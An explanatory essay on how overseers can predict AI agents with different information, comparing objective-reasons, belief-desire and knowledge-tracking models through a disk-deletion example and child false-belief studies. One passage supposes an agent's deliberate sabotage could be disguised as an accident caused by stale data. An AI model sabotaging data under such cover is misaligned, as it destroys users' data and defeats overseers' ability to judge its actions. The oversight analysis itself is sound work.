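# Predicting AI agents whose information differs from their overseer's

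## How an agent's information can differ from its overseer's

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as opening files, running commands and sending messages. Its overseer is the person, team or second AI system that has to predict, judge or stop what it does. The two seldom have the same information. The agent may have read a log file that the overseer never opened, or the overseer may have heard about a change that nobody mentioned to the agent. Any such difference is an information gap, and it makes prediction harder because the overseer has to decide whose information to predict from. Much of the vocabulary comes from psychologists, who were studying the same problem in people long before there were AI agents to oversee.

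Suppose an operator tells an agent to free disk space by deleting an old backup. The agent reads the inventory, a file that lists what each folder holds, and finds the backup in folder A. An engineer then moves the backup to folder B and puts the live customer database in A. Folder C holds unrelated files. The overseer knows about the move, but the agent does not. The agent could discover the change by looking inside the folder before deleting it, but suppose it doesn't look. Which folder should the overseer expect it to delete?

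One answer is B, because the job is to delete the backup and the backup is in B, so the agent has reason to delete that folder. "Reason" here means an objective reason, which is a fact that counts in favour of an action given a goal, whether or not the agent is aware of it. *The practical other* (Perner, Priewasser and Roessler, 2018) uses the example of going to a cafeteria to eat. A hungry person has reason to go because there is food there, and if the cafeteria turns out to be closed, that person was wrong to think there was a good reason to go. An overseer uses the objective-reasons model when they expect an agent to do whatever the facts, as the overseer sees them, give it reason to do. Psychologists call this way of making predictions "teleology".

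Another answer is that the agent will delete A, because it wants the backup gone and believes the backup is there. The belief-desire model predicts that an agent will do what would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true, and deleting A would remove the backup if it were in A. The agent has a false belief, meaning that it takes something untrue to be true and acts on it. This use of "belief" doesn't require the agent to be conscious, only that the old inventory entry influences its command.

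The last answer is that the agent does not know where the backup is. An overseer who uses the knowledge-tracking model marks which of the facts they know the agent also knows, and leaves "the backup is in B" unmarked. The model cannot represent a belief that the overseer does not share, such as "the backup is in A". Philosophers call such a model factive, since nobody can know something that is false. Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026) developed a formal version in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*. In their version, the observer expects an actor who lacks the relevant knowledge to be equally likely to go to any of the available boxes, which would give each of three folders a one-in-three chance.

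### Ignorance, error, luck and better information

Quillien and Taylor-Davies use a small guessing task in which two chance events create several kinds of gap between what an actor and an observer know. An item goes into one of several boxes, and the actor may or may not see which. The item may then move, out of the actor's sight, to a box drawn at random. The actor picks a box, and the observer, who has seen everything, predicts the pick. An actor who saw nothing is ignorant. An actor who saw the item go in has knowledge if no move followed, and usually has a false belief if one did. The random draw can also land on the original box, as it does one time in three with three boxes, and the actor's belief is then true by accident.

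Each of these has a counterpart in the disk example. For ignorance, suppose the agent skips the inventory. The objective-reasons model still predicts B, because the backup is there. The belief-desire model predicts that the agent, which has no belief about the location, will search or ask the operator, and will guess if neither works. The knowledge-tracking model gives much the same result.

The original story is a case of error, which is worse than ignorance. An agent that wrongly believes it knows where the backup is has no reason to look for it, unlike an agent that has no idea. The knowledge-tracking model labels both "does not know", although they are likely to behave quite differently.

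Suppose the engineer moves the backup to B, and an hour later a colleague puts everything back. The agent, unaware of either move, deletes A, which is correct. In *Knowledge before Belief*, Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues describe a man, John, who believes he has a house key in his pocket. That key fell out as soon as he put it in, but he has forgotten that there is another in his jacket's other pocket. His belief is true, yet most people would not say that he *knows* he has a key on him. The agent is in the same position. The objective-reasons and belief-desire models both predict that it will delete A, while the knowledge-tracking model still classes it as not knowing and spreads probability across the options. An overseer who checks only outcomes will record a success and won't learn that the inventory is stale, which will matter the next time somebody moves a folder.

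The box task doesn't cover cases where the observer is the one who lacks information. Suppose the engineer's note about the move reaches the agent but not the overseer, who still relies on the old inventory. If the overseer doesn't know the note exists, all three models wrongly predict A. The agent deletes B, and to the overseer it appears to have wiped a folder that nobody asked it to touch. An overseer who knows that there is a note, but not its contents, can do better. Phillips and colleagues point out that a person can say that Suzy knows where to buy an Italian newspaper without knowing where to buy one themselves. They call this egocentric ignorance, as opposed to altercentric ignorance, where the other party lacks the fact. Similarly, the overseer can expect the agent to delete the right folder without knowing which folder that is.

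In the final case, the engineer tells nobody. The agent and overseer both rely on the old inventory, so their information matches but differs from what is on the disk. Every model predicts that the agent will delete A, and it does. This destroys the customer database, so a model can predict the agent's action correctly without predicting its result.

The table sets the predictions side by side. In the row where the agent knows more, the overseer is unaware of the note.

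| Situation | Backup is in | Objective-reasons model | Belief-desire model | Knowledge-tracking model | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both are correctly informed | A | A | A | A | Deletes A |
| Agent is ignorant | B | B | Search, ask or guess | Any folder | Searches, asks or guesses |
| Agent is mistaken | B | B | A | Any folder | Deletes A |
| Agent is right by luck | A | A | A | Any folder | Deletes A |
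| Agent knows more | B | A | A | A | Deletes B |
| Both are mistaken | B | A | A | A | Deletes A |

### The false-belief task

The top row is the ordinary case, in which the inventory is accurate and everyone has read it. Even a year of correct predictions by an overseer in this case would not show which model produced them.

Developmental psychologists had this problem with children. A small child who says that Mum will look for the milk in the fridge may be thinking about what Mum believes, or may just be reporting where the milk is. *Beliefs about beliefs* (Wimmer and Perner, 1983) introduced a test that distinguishes the two. In the familiar version, a child watches a boy called Max put his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and go off to play. The child then sees Max's mother move the chocolate to a drawer while he is away. When Max comes back, the experimenter asks the child where he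 will look for it.

Adults answer "in the cupboard". In Wimmer and Perner's study, none of the three-to-four-year-olds got this right in both stories they heard, compared with 57% of the four-to-six-year-olds and 86% of the six-to-nine-year-olds. Forgetting does not explain most of the mistakes. When four-to-six-year-olds answered wrongly, they had forgotten the original location only about a fifth of the time.

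In a later version, now the standard one, Sally leaves a marble in her basket and goes outside, and Anne moves it to a box. *Three-year-olds' theories of mind in actions and words* explains that a child who ignores Sally's beliefs can predict her action only from her desire and the real state of the world. Sally wants the marble and the marble is in the box, so the child expects her to look in the box. This is the objective-reasons model, the same reasoning that leads an overseer to folder B.

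The younger children make a systematic error rather than guessing. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled results from 178 studies. Nearly all the tests offered two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. At 30 months, the youngest age in the data, children were wrong more than 80% of the time. They stayed below chance until about 41 months, reached 50% correct at 44 months, and were reliably above chance from 48 months. It made little difference whether the experimenter asked where Max would look, what he would think or what he would say. Presenting the move as a deliberate trick on Max improved answers at every age, but children still went from mostly wrong to mostly right as they got older.

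Scores below chance are more informative than scores at chance. With two locations, a child who always used the objective-reasons model would get every question wrong, one who always used the belief-desire model would get every question right, and one who registered only that Max does not know would have to guess and would score near 50%. These three ways of predicting agree whenever Max has seen everything, but give different scores once his mother moves the chocolate. The 50% at 44 months is harder to interpret, since it could come from children who guess or from a mixture of children who confidently give opposite answers. Perner and colleagues take the early errors as a sign that children under about four predict from the facts.

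However, failing the test does not prove that a child has no idea of belief. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the child must also follow two characters through a story, work out that Sally could not have seen the switch, remember both locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should* look. A child who misunderstands the question in this way could reasonably answer "in the box."

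Some researchers have tried to avoid these demands by tracking where toddlers look instead of asking them questions, and have reported sensitivity to false beliefs at much younger ages. A large multi-lab study, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, is a reason for caution about such reports. It tested the simpler distinction between an agent who knows and one who is ignorant. The anticipatory looks of 703 adults differed depending on whether the agent knew or was ignorant, but those of 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not. It is unclear whether the toddlers lacked the ability or the test failed to detect it.

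Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a neural network called ToMnet to watch artificial agents in small grid worlds and predict their behavior. ToMnet could see the whole grid and every move, but had no access to an agent's internal parameters or rewards. Some agents could see only part of their surroundings, so they could have less information than ToMnet and be wrong about where things were. After training on such agents, ToMnet made predictions that allowed for their false beliefs, and it passed a version of the Sally-Anne test. An AI monitor is in a similar position when it can see the whole disk but the agent it watches has only an old inventory.

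### What a wrong prediction costs

An overseer who expects the agent to delete B will let the command run, because removing the backup would free disk space. Instead, the command deletes the customer database. The overseer had every fact needed to foresee this, but doing so requires using the agent's outdated map of the disk to work out which folder the command will hit, and the true map to work out what is in that folder. The knowledge-tracking model cannot single out A, but it gives a one in three chance of losing the database, which may be reason enough to stop the command.

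The overseer can also go wrong afterwards, when explaining what happened. An overseer who explains actions by the facts alone will ask what goal could give an agent reason to delete a live customer database, and may conclude that it was sabotage. The belief-desire model instead explains the deletion by an ordinary goal and an outdated inventory. The difference matters because an outdated inventory only needs an update, while an agent that sets out to destroy data needs to be taken out of service. An outdated inventory can also make real sabotage look like an accident.

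An investigator can try to tell these explanations apart by reading the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before it acts or answers, to see which folder it thought held the backup. Another method is resampling, or rerunning the model from a chosen point in a recorded run, often after editing the evidence it sees, to check whether its actions change. Here, the investigator would correct the inventory and rerun the agent from just before the deletion. If it now deletes B, the old entry probably caused it to delete A. If it still deletes A, the innocent explanation is less likely.

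Judgments of honesty are open to the same mistake. Wimmer and Perner continued their stories by having the protagonist either try to deceive a rival about the object's location or try to help a friend find it. Children who had understood that he was mistaken worked out 85% of the time that he would send the rival to the object's actual location and the friend to its old one. His lie is then true and his honest answer false, so an overseer who compared his statements only with the facts would take the honest answer for the lie.

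## Predicting from objective reasons

Josef Perner, the psychologist who helped devise the false-belief task, and the philosopher Johannes Roessler think the objective-reasons model is close to how people ordinarily understand one another, even though it picks the wrong folder in the disk example. In their view, beliefs matter mainly when somebody is mistaken.

Perner and Roessler (2012), in *From infants' to children's appreciation of belief*, start their case with how people decide what to do themselves. Someone who remembers a two o'clock staff meeting and wonders whether to leave now will check the time. Perner and Roessler point out that it would not be sensible to look for evidence of whether one *believes* it is two. The same reasoning works for other people, because reasons are public. If a colleague is hungry and the cafeteria has food, anyone who knows these facts can see why the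 colleague should go there, without a theory of how inner states cause behaviour.

Perner and colleagues predict actions from reasons by assuming that people do what they have good reason to do, if they are able to. A hungry colleague who has just had a knee operation has the same reason to go to the cafeteria but won't walk there, being unable to. They also argue that beliefs explain actions only through reasons. Someone's belief that the cafeteria is open explains why they walk there because, if it were open, they would have good reason to go.

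Describing an agent's goal need not mean describing its mind, even though having a goal means wanting something. Roessler and Perner argue in *Pro-social cognition* that talk of what people want is often just talk of the goals they are pursuing. If Max is taking an umbrella in order to stay dry, it follows that he wants to stay dry, and saying so adds nothing about his mind. This is easy to accept for an AI agent with written instructions, because the overseer can usually read the goal in them. When the agent is also well informed, the overseer needs only the task and the state of the disk to predict what it will do, and these are easier to check than what the agent believes.

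### Infants and efficient means

The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed a simpler version of the model for infants. In their account, infants from about nine months understand an action in terms of a goal, the physical constraints of the scene and the movement itself. Infants expect the agent to reach the goal by the most efficient means the constraints allow, so it should go round a wall in its way, and go straight once the wall is gone. According to *When shapes are more than shapes*, older children keep the efficiency principle but apply it to the agent's desires, which define the goals, and beliefs, which shape the constraints.

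Perner's version, which comes from Aristotle, requires a goal to be worth having. Gergely and Csibra's less demanding version requires only a system that keeps reaching the same end state as circumstances change, as a thermostat does. Their version suits AI agents better because an overseer can work out the efficient route to a goal without approving of the goal.

Perner and colleagues tested their stricter requirement with a dice game for three, in which children could take beads from a common store or raid each other's stacks. A child who thinks goals have to be objectively desirable should see no point in raiding, because it cannot then be good both for a player's stack to grow and for a rival to shrink it. Children who passed a false-belief test raided two and a half times as often as those who failed. If one agent had instructions to free disk space and another to keep a copy of everything,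 an overseer who judged goals as the younger children seem to would be puzzled when the two kept undoing each other's work.

### The method, step by step

An overseer can apply the objective-reasons model in four steps:

1. Identify the agent's goal.
2. List the facts that bear on it, including what the agent is able to do.
3. Find the action those facts favour.
4. Predict that action.

In the disk example, the goal is to delete the old backup, which is in folder B, and the agent can delete it. The overseer therefore predicts that the agent will delete folder B, but the agent deletes folder A.

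The mistake is entirely in step 2, where the list includes "the backup is in B", a fact the agent never received. The overseer has the right goal, and the reasoning from the list to the action is sound.

Perner and colleagues offer a partial remedy within the method. They treat access to information as part of what a person is able to do, like having a working knee, so a fact cannot be a person's reason for acting if the person has no access to it. An overseer who follows this rule will cross "the backup is in B" off the list. This prevents the wrong prediction but doesn't produce the right one, because the list no longer gives a location for the backup, which step 3 needs.

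### Reasoning inside the agent's perspective

In Perner and Roessler's full repair, the predictor crosses off events instead of facts. The predictor keeps what they call an experiential record for the other person, which contains everything that has happened except what that person missed. The agent's record includes reading the inventory, which listed the backup in A, but not the engineer's move. Leaving out the move gives the overseer a complete picture of the disk, with the backup still in A. Steps 3 and 4 then run as before. If the engineer had moved nothing, the backup would be in A and there would be good reason to delete A, so the overseer predicts that the agent will delete A.

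They call this teleology-in-perspective, and call the unrepaired method pure teleology. They think children make the change at about four, when they start to pass the false-belief task. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) place it among the accounts on which children come to understand beliefs in steps.

The repair replaces the question "Where does the agent think the backup is?" with a counterfactual question about the disk, "Where would the backup be if the engineer had not moved it?" This works when what someone has seen determines what they believe, as in the standard test stories, and Perner and colleagues limit their recipe to such cases. But an agent can also misread what it sees. If it took the inventory's "A" for a "C", it would delete C, while someone predicting from a perfect record of the files it had opened would still expect it to delete A.

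Teleology-in-perspective and the belief-desire model both predict A, and they should agree in every other case where the predictor reasons correctly. In *If teleology is the answer, what was the question?*, published in Cognition and Culture, the philosopher Pierre Jacob says that teleology-in-perspective matches a well-known account by Donald Davidson, in which an agent's belief and desire are both the reason for an action and its cause. Perner and colleagues reply that the two involve different thinking. Someone using a belief-desire theory reasons about Max by applying a generalisation about what people with given beliefs and desires do, while someone using teleology-in-perspective reasons about the chocolate, under a supposition.

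For an overseer, this is a difference in working method. With either method, the overseer must first find out what the agent takes to be true, which is usually the hard part. Psychologists can test the difference, because people who answer belief questions by counterfactual reasoning should get them wrong whenever that reasoning goes wrong.

### Belief questions and counterfactual questions

Riggs and colleagues (1998) found that three- and four-year-olds who can say where Max will look for his chocolate (a false-belief question) also tend to know where the chocolate would be if his mother had not baked a cake (a counterfactual question). Later studies found that the correlation remained after controlling for age, language or working memory, but it could still have many causes. In *Extended difficulties with counterfactuals persist in reasoning with false beliefs*, Rafetseder, O'Brien and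 colleagues (2021) therefore made the counterfactual question harder, to see whether the false-belief question became harder too.

They tested 60 children aged 7 to 14 and 20 adults with a doll's house. A mother puts sweets in the kitchen for her tall son and short daughter, and whichever child finds them takes them to their own room. In the hard version, the sweets are on a high shelf that the daughter can't reach. The son takes them, ducking so that his mother thinks she has glimpsed his sister. Participants had to say where the mother thinks the sweets are, and where the sweets would be if the girl had come instead of the boy. The answer to both is the high shelf. The tempting wrong answer is the girl's room, which ignores that she couldn't have reached them.

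In the easy version, the sweets are at the bottom of the cupboard and the girl takes them while wearing her brother's sweater. The answer to both questions is now the boy's room, and a child who forgets about the shelves will still answer correctly. Each participant also heard a similar pair of stories about a squirrel. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of two.

| Age | Hard: belief | Hard: counterfactual | Easy: belief | Easy: counterfactual |
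| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7–8 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 1.85 | 1.80 |
| 9–11 | 0.95 | 1.35 | 1.95 | 1.85 |
| 12–14 | 1.40 | 1.35 | 1.90 | 1.75 |
| Adults | 1.70 | 1.80 | 1.95 | 1.90 |

Everyone could say whom the mother thought she had seen, so they all understood that she was mistaken. But the younger children misjudged what followed from her mistake, and they usually made the same error on both kinds of question. Scores on the two kinds correlated at 0.56, or 0.47 after controlling for age.

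A second experiment used a simpler story with 85 children aged 3 to 12. While the mother is out, the sweets slide off the shelf and a dog takes them to the garden. She later sees her son leave the kitchen for his room and assumes he has taken the sweets with him as usual. Many children said instead that she would think the sweets were still on the shelf, and that the sweets would be there if they had not fallen. The correlation between answers about her belief and answers about where the sweets would have been was 0.73, or 0.56 after controlling for age.

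An overseer could make this mistake too. Suppose a nightly job moves everything in folder A to an archive, and the agent knows about the job. Before the job runs, an engineer moves the backup from A to folder B without telling the agent. The agent will look in the archive, because the job would have moved the backup there if the engineer had left it alone. An overseer who imagines the engineer's move undone, but forgets that the job would then have archived the backup, will expect the agent to look in A.

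Rafetseder and colleagues conclude that people use counterfactual reasoning to work out beliefs. The shared errors are good evidence for this, because the mother does not reason counterfactually. She thinks that her daughter can't reach the shelf, so a child who was only retracing the mother's thoughts would have no obvious reason to make the same error as on the counterfactual question. Children may instead neglect background facts whenever they have to trace the consequences of a supposed event. The results also don't rule out belief attribution, since a child could use counterfactual reasoning to work out what the mother believes and then attribute that belief to her.

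### Why toddlers help someone who is mistaken

*Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm* (Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2009) reported that children under four can use somebody's false belief to work out what that person wants. They should not be able to do this if they predict from the facts alone. In the experiment, a man puts a toy caterpillar in one of two boxes. An assistant moves it to the other box, either sneakily while he is out of the room or openly while he watches, and locks both boxes when he isn't looking. The man goes to the box he originally used, fails to open it and looks puzzled. The child knows how to unlock the boxes and can help.

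A man who saw the switch can't be trying to get the toy, so the child should help him open the box he is pulling at. A man who missed it probably wants the toy, so the child should fetch it from the other box. Among the 18-month-olds, 21 of 25 helped him open the empty box when he had seen the switch, and 18 of 25 went to the box with the toy when he had not. The results for two-and-a-half-year-olds were similar, at 9 of 12 and 10 of 12. At 16 months, 20 of 25 went to the toy when he had missed the switch, but the children did no better than chance when he had seen it. Buttelmann and colleagues argue that the older children must have understood that he thought the toy was still in the first box.

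Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues, in *Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind*, noticed that the two scenes differ in more than the man's belief. Sneaking the toy away suggests that it is his, that he still wants it, or that this is a game of hide and seek. Calmly watching somebody else move it gives the opposite impression. A child who sees the toy sneaked away could therefore know that the man wants it before he touches either box. When he then goes to the wrong box, the child can correct him simply because the toy isn't there.

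To separate the two explanations, they added a third box that had never held the toy. A woman playing the toy's owner missed the switch and then tried to open the third box. If children worked out her goal from her belief, they should have helped her open it, since she had no reason to think the toy was there. If they already knew that she wanted the toy, they should have fetched it. Of the 24 children who went to one of these two boxes, 18 went to the one with the toy. This result was about 18 times as likely under the teleological prediction as under the assumption that children had no preference. The prediction attributed to Buttelmann and colleagues fit the result far worse than that assumption did.

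This evidence has weaknesses. When Priewasser and colleagues first repeated the original two-box experiment with 28 children, 13 of 14 went to the toy after the owner had missed the switch, but so did 8 of 14 when she had seen it. In the original, only 7 of 37 did so when she had seen it. The only explanation the researchers could offer for the difference was that most of the children seemed unsure what was expected of them. In the three-box study, just over half of the children chose the middle box, whatever was in it, and the pattern from the two-box study reappeared clearly only when the researchers excluded those choices.

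One of Jacob's two further objections in Cognition and Culture's *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?* is that children can see the switch as sneaky only if they realise it is meant to give the owner a false belief. Three of the researchers replied in the comments that young children love hide and seek well before they understand this, and hardly seem to notice that a hider has to keep the seeker ignorant.

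He also denies that the belief-based account predicts help with the third box. The owner never put anything there, so her pulling at it makes no sense, and a baffled child who knows the owner wants her toy might hand it over. The researchers replied that this undermines the original argument. If the child can tell from the start of the scene that the owner wants the toy, fetching it does not show that the child used the owner's belief. They are right about that, though toddlers might represent the belief as well.

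Results from adults give another reason for doubt. *Mindreading in the balance* reports a version of the task in which 36 of 42 adults helped with the box the other person was struggling to open, whether or not that person had seen the switch. Adults understand false beliefs, so which box someone helps with is a poor measure of that understanding.

Jacob can also point to more than thirty other studies that report an early grasp of false belief, but some of the best known have failed to replicate. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated an influential eye-tracking experiment with 160 toddlers and found no sign that they anticipated the agent's action, even though two of the original authors were on the team. Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Actions do not speak louder than words in an interactive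 false belief task*, could not reproduce another helping-style result, in which 17-month-olds seemed to use a speaker's false belief to work out which object she was asking for. They consider Buttelmann's finding at least partly replicable, but accept that toddlers may solve the task by teleological reasoning.

One strength of the objective-reasons model is that a helper who knows the goal and the facts can correct a mistake without knowing what caused it. An overseer who knows that the backup is in B, and who sees a command to delete A or C before it runs, can block the command whether the agent has an old inventory, has misread a new one or is guessing.

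### Can facts cause actions?

Jacob also objects, more generally, that a fact nobody has registered can't make anyone do anything. Food in the cafeteria may justify going there, but a person walks there because of a mental state. Perner and Roessler respond that one fact can causally explain another if the second would not have held without the first. Jacob finds this condition too weak, because mathematical facts also depend on each other in this way, and nobody thinks that one causes another.

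For prediction, however, it is enough that actions vary with the facts, even if the facts don't cause them directly. Actions do vary this way when the agent is well informed. If the backup had been in C, an accurate inventory would have listed it there, and the agent would have deleted C. Jacob is right that something in the agent has to carry the information, and the model fails when nothing does.

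He also objects that the false-belief task asks children to predict where Max will look, whereas reasons are for explaining or justifying what someone has done. The assumption that people do what they have good reason to do is meant to allow predictions from reasons. Jacob argues that it commits Perner and Roessler to the view that young children cannot tell a successful action from a failed one. That doesn't seem to follow, because someone who knows that Max wants his chocolate and that the cupboard is empty can tell that looking there will fail, even with no idea why he would look there.

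### Do adults predict this way?

Even if three-year-olds predict from the facts, adults may not. Perner and Frank Esken give the example of a baker who gets up at three in the morning because the bread has to be ready by seven. The explanation sounds complete without mentioning mental states, but Peters (2019), in *Teleology and mentalizing in the explanation of action*, thinks it is shorthand for one that does. The sentence "Jane called her husband because she was late for dinner, but she didn't believe she was late" sounds wrong, which Peters takes as a sign that the explanation without the last clause already attributes the belief to her.

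A defender of teleology-in-perspective can reply that the sentence's oddness shows something weaker, because the view already requires Jane to be aware of a fact for it to be her reason. If she doesn't believe she is late, she doesn't know it either, so the sentence would sound just as odd to someone who tracked only what she knows.

Peters also uses data from the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, who collected over 6,000 explanations of actions from more than 700 people. Participants gave the agent's reasons in 80% of explanations of their own behaviour and 60% of explanations of other people's. Malle counts all such reasons as references to beliefs and desires, even those like "because she was late", which don't name a mental state and were more common than those that do. The remaining explanations mostly cited background causes such as laziness or upbringing. Peters argues that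 if people understood others by the same reasoning they use for themselves, the two percentages should be similar. The gap remained even when participants knew the other person well.

Asking participants to make the other person look good almost did. The percentages therefore depend partly on the impression a speaker wants to give, so they are an uncertain guide to how the speaker worked out the action. They also come from explanations of past actions. Someone might predict that a commuter will run for the train just by looking at the platform clock, and still say "she thought she'd miss it" when asked why she ran. To find out how adults predict, researchers would have to ask them what the other person will do before it happens, without hinting that the person might be misinformed.

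## Predicting from beliefs and desires

Suppose an overseer runs three copies of one agent on the same disk. Each has been told to delete the old backup, which has been moved from folder A to folder B. The first copy has read the old inventory, which lists the backup in A, so it deletes A. The second has read the engineer's note about the move, so it deletes B. The third has also read the old inventory but misread "A" as "C", so it deletes C.

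The copies share a goal and a disk, so neither the goal nor the disk can explain why they act differently. Predicting from the facts alone gives folder B for all three, and tracking what each copy knows predicts a specific folder only for the second. Teleology-in-perspective also gets the first copy right, but not the third, which misread the file. The belief-desire model predicts the right folder for all three, provided the overseer knows what each copy believes. This is the best argument for the model, because when agents want the same thing in the same world, their beliefs determine both whether they will make a mistake and which mistake they will make.

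### The intentional stance

The best-known description of this way of predicting comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *True Believers* (1981), he calls it the intentional stance and contrasts it with two others. In the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from its material make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume it will do what its designers meant it to do, as people do when they trust an alarm clock without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance is for cases where neither of these is practical. A language-model agent is usually such a case, because no one can trace billions of numbers by hand, and knowing that its designers built it to follow instructions isn't enough to predict which folder it will delete.

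Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. They work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. They then predict that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals.

Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute every truth that is relevant to the system's interests and that its experience so far has made available. He admits that this credits agents with slightly too much, since they forget things, and that it leaves out false beliefs. Attributing a false belief requires explaining how it arose, and Dennett thinks that explanation consists mainly of true beliefs. Someone who wrongly believes what Jones told them may be right that Jones said it, is clever and meant no deception. Likewise, the first copy of the agent is right that the inventory lists the backup in A, and that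 inventories are usually accurate. An overseer can therefore work out which false beliefs an agent may hold by looking for an old file or a wrong message that a sensible agent would have trusted.

Dennett also argues that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really is a believer, and he is willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is warm enough. An overseer can use the strategy without accepting this claim. A more practical problem is that the rule for attributing beliefs doesn't indicate how sure the agent is. An agent that is almost certain about the backup will delete the folder at once, while one with doubts may look inside first.

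### Bayesian theory of mind

The formal version of the model handles this by replacing beliefs with probabilities. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, set it out as an account of how people reason about each other's beliefs and desires. The agent in the model forms beliefs from what it observes and then plans the actions that should serve its desires best. For a single decision, the model needs these quantities:

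- *s* is a possible state of the world. Here it is the folder that holds the backup.
- *b(s)* is the probability that the agent gives to *s* at the start.
- *o* is what the agent observes, such as an inventory entry.
- *P(o | s)* is how likely the agent thinks it is to observe *o* if *s* is the true state.
- *a* is an action, and *u(a, s)* is its utility, or how well it serves the agent's desires if *s* is true.

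When the agent observes something, it updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, where the sum runs over every possible state *s′*:

*b(s | o) = b(s) × P(o | s) ÷ Σ b(s′) × P(o | s′)*

It then works out the expected value of each action by weighting the action's utility in each state by the probability of that state:

*EV(a) = Σ b(s | o) × u(a, s)*

A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected value. To allow for mistakes, the model gives each action a probability proportional to *exp(β × EV(a))*, where *EV(a)* is the action's expected value. If β is large, the agent nearly always picks the best action, and if β is zero, it is equally likely to pick any action.

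Suppose the agent starts by giving each of the three folders a probability of one third. It believes that inventory entries are right 95% of the time and that errors are equally likely to name either of the other folders. After reading in the inventory that the backup is in A, it gives A a probability of 0.95, and B and C 0.025 each. Deleting the backup is worth 1, and deleting anything else is worth −5. The expected value of deleting A is therefore 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−5) = 0.70, and that of deleting B is −4.85. The agent can also list the folders' contents first, which takes time worth 0.05 but guarantees that it deletes the right folder, for a value of 0.95. Since this is higher than 0.70, the agent should list the contents before deleting anything.

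Now suppose another agent thinks inventory entries are right 99.9% of the time. Deleting A at once is worth 0.994 to this agent, so it has no reason to look first, which would subtract 0.05. Both agents believe the backup is in A and want it deleted, but only the more confident one deletes A without looking and destroys the customer database.

### Averaging over what the agent may have seen

These calculations assume that the overseer knows what the agent has read and how far it trusts it. An overseer who doesn't know can make a prediction for each possibility and average them:

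*P(a) = Σ w(o) × P(a | o)*

Here *w(o)* is the overseer's probability that the agent observed *o*, and *P(a | o)* is the probability that an agent that observed *o* would take action *a*. The sum covers everything the agent may have observed, including the case where it observed nothing.

Suppose the overseer is 90% sure that the agent read the old inventory. The overseer can't tell how much the agent trusts inventories, so it estimates a 30% chance that the agent, if it did read the inventory, will list the folders again before acting. If the agent never read the inventory, it has to list the folders to find the backup. Any agent that lists them will see that the backup is in B.

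| What the agent does | Probability | Folder it deletes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the inventory and acts on it | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | A |
| Reads the inventory, then lists the folders | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | B |
| Never reads the inventory, so lists the folders | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | B |

The agent has a 0.63 chance of deleting folder A, and the database with it. An overseer who used the objective-reasons model would have estimated that chance as zero.

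The 90% and the 30% are estimates, but the decision to stop the command doesn't depend on their being exact. If the overseer halved both the chance that the agent read the inventory and the chance that it would then act without looking, the risk would still be 0.45 × 0.35, or about 0.16. Few people would accept that risk to a live database to save some disk space.

The breakdown also shows that finding out whether the agent will look before it deletes is much more useful than confirming that it has read the inventory. If a log confirmed that the agent had read the inventory, the risk would rise only from 0.63 to 0.70. If the overseer could raise the chance that the agent looks first from 30% to 95%, the risk would fall to 0.045.

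### The food-truck experiments

Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, call a model that predicts actions from assumed beliefs and goals a forward model, and one that infers beliefs and goals from actions an inverse model. The disk calculation uses a forward model. The main experimental test of Bayesian theory of mind inverts the same model to find which beliefs and desires would make an observed action likely.

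In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), participants watched short animations of a student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. The student walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that the student wanted Mexican food most and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. They couldn't have reached this answer by assuming that the student was heading for a truck that was there, because the Mexican truck wasn't on campus.

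Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. In a second experiment, 176 participants saw only the path a person took while looking for a food cart, and had to work out where three carts were. They knew which carts the person preferred, and that the person's two favorites might be closed.

Baker and colleagues compared the participants' average ratings with those from the full model and from three simpler ones. The first assumed that the student already knew where everything was, so the student's beliefs were always true. The second assumed that walking took no effort. The third left out beliefs, desires and planning, and used only statistical links between ratings and movement towards or away from each spot. The table shows the correlation between each model's ratings and the participants', where 1 is perfect agreement.

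| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Beliefs always true | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The −0.02 is unsurprising, because a model that assumes true beliefs cannot represent a student who expected the wrong truck. The fall from 0.91 to 0.72 on desires is more informative. An observer who assumes the student knew the Lebanese truck was behind the building cannot explain why the student walked there and back, and also misjudges what the student wanted. An overseer who interprets the deletion of folder A as sabotage may be making the same mistake.

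The cues-only model did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77 against 0.78), which weakens the claim that people must reason about minds to make such judgements. The researchers defend the full model by pointing out that the cues-only ratings fell into two clusters while people's ratings varied more finely, and that the cues worked poorly for desires and cart locations. They also had to refit the cues for each experiment, using ten weights in the first and 48 in the second.

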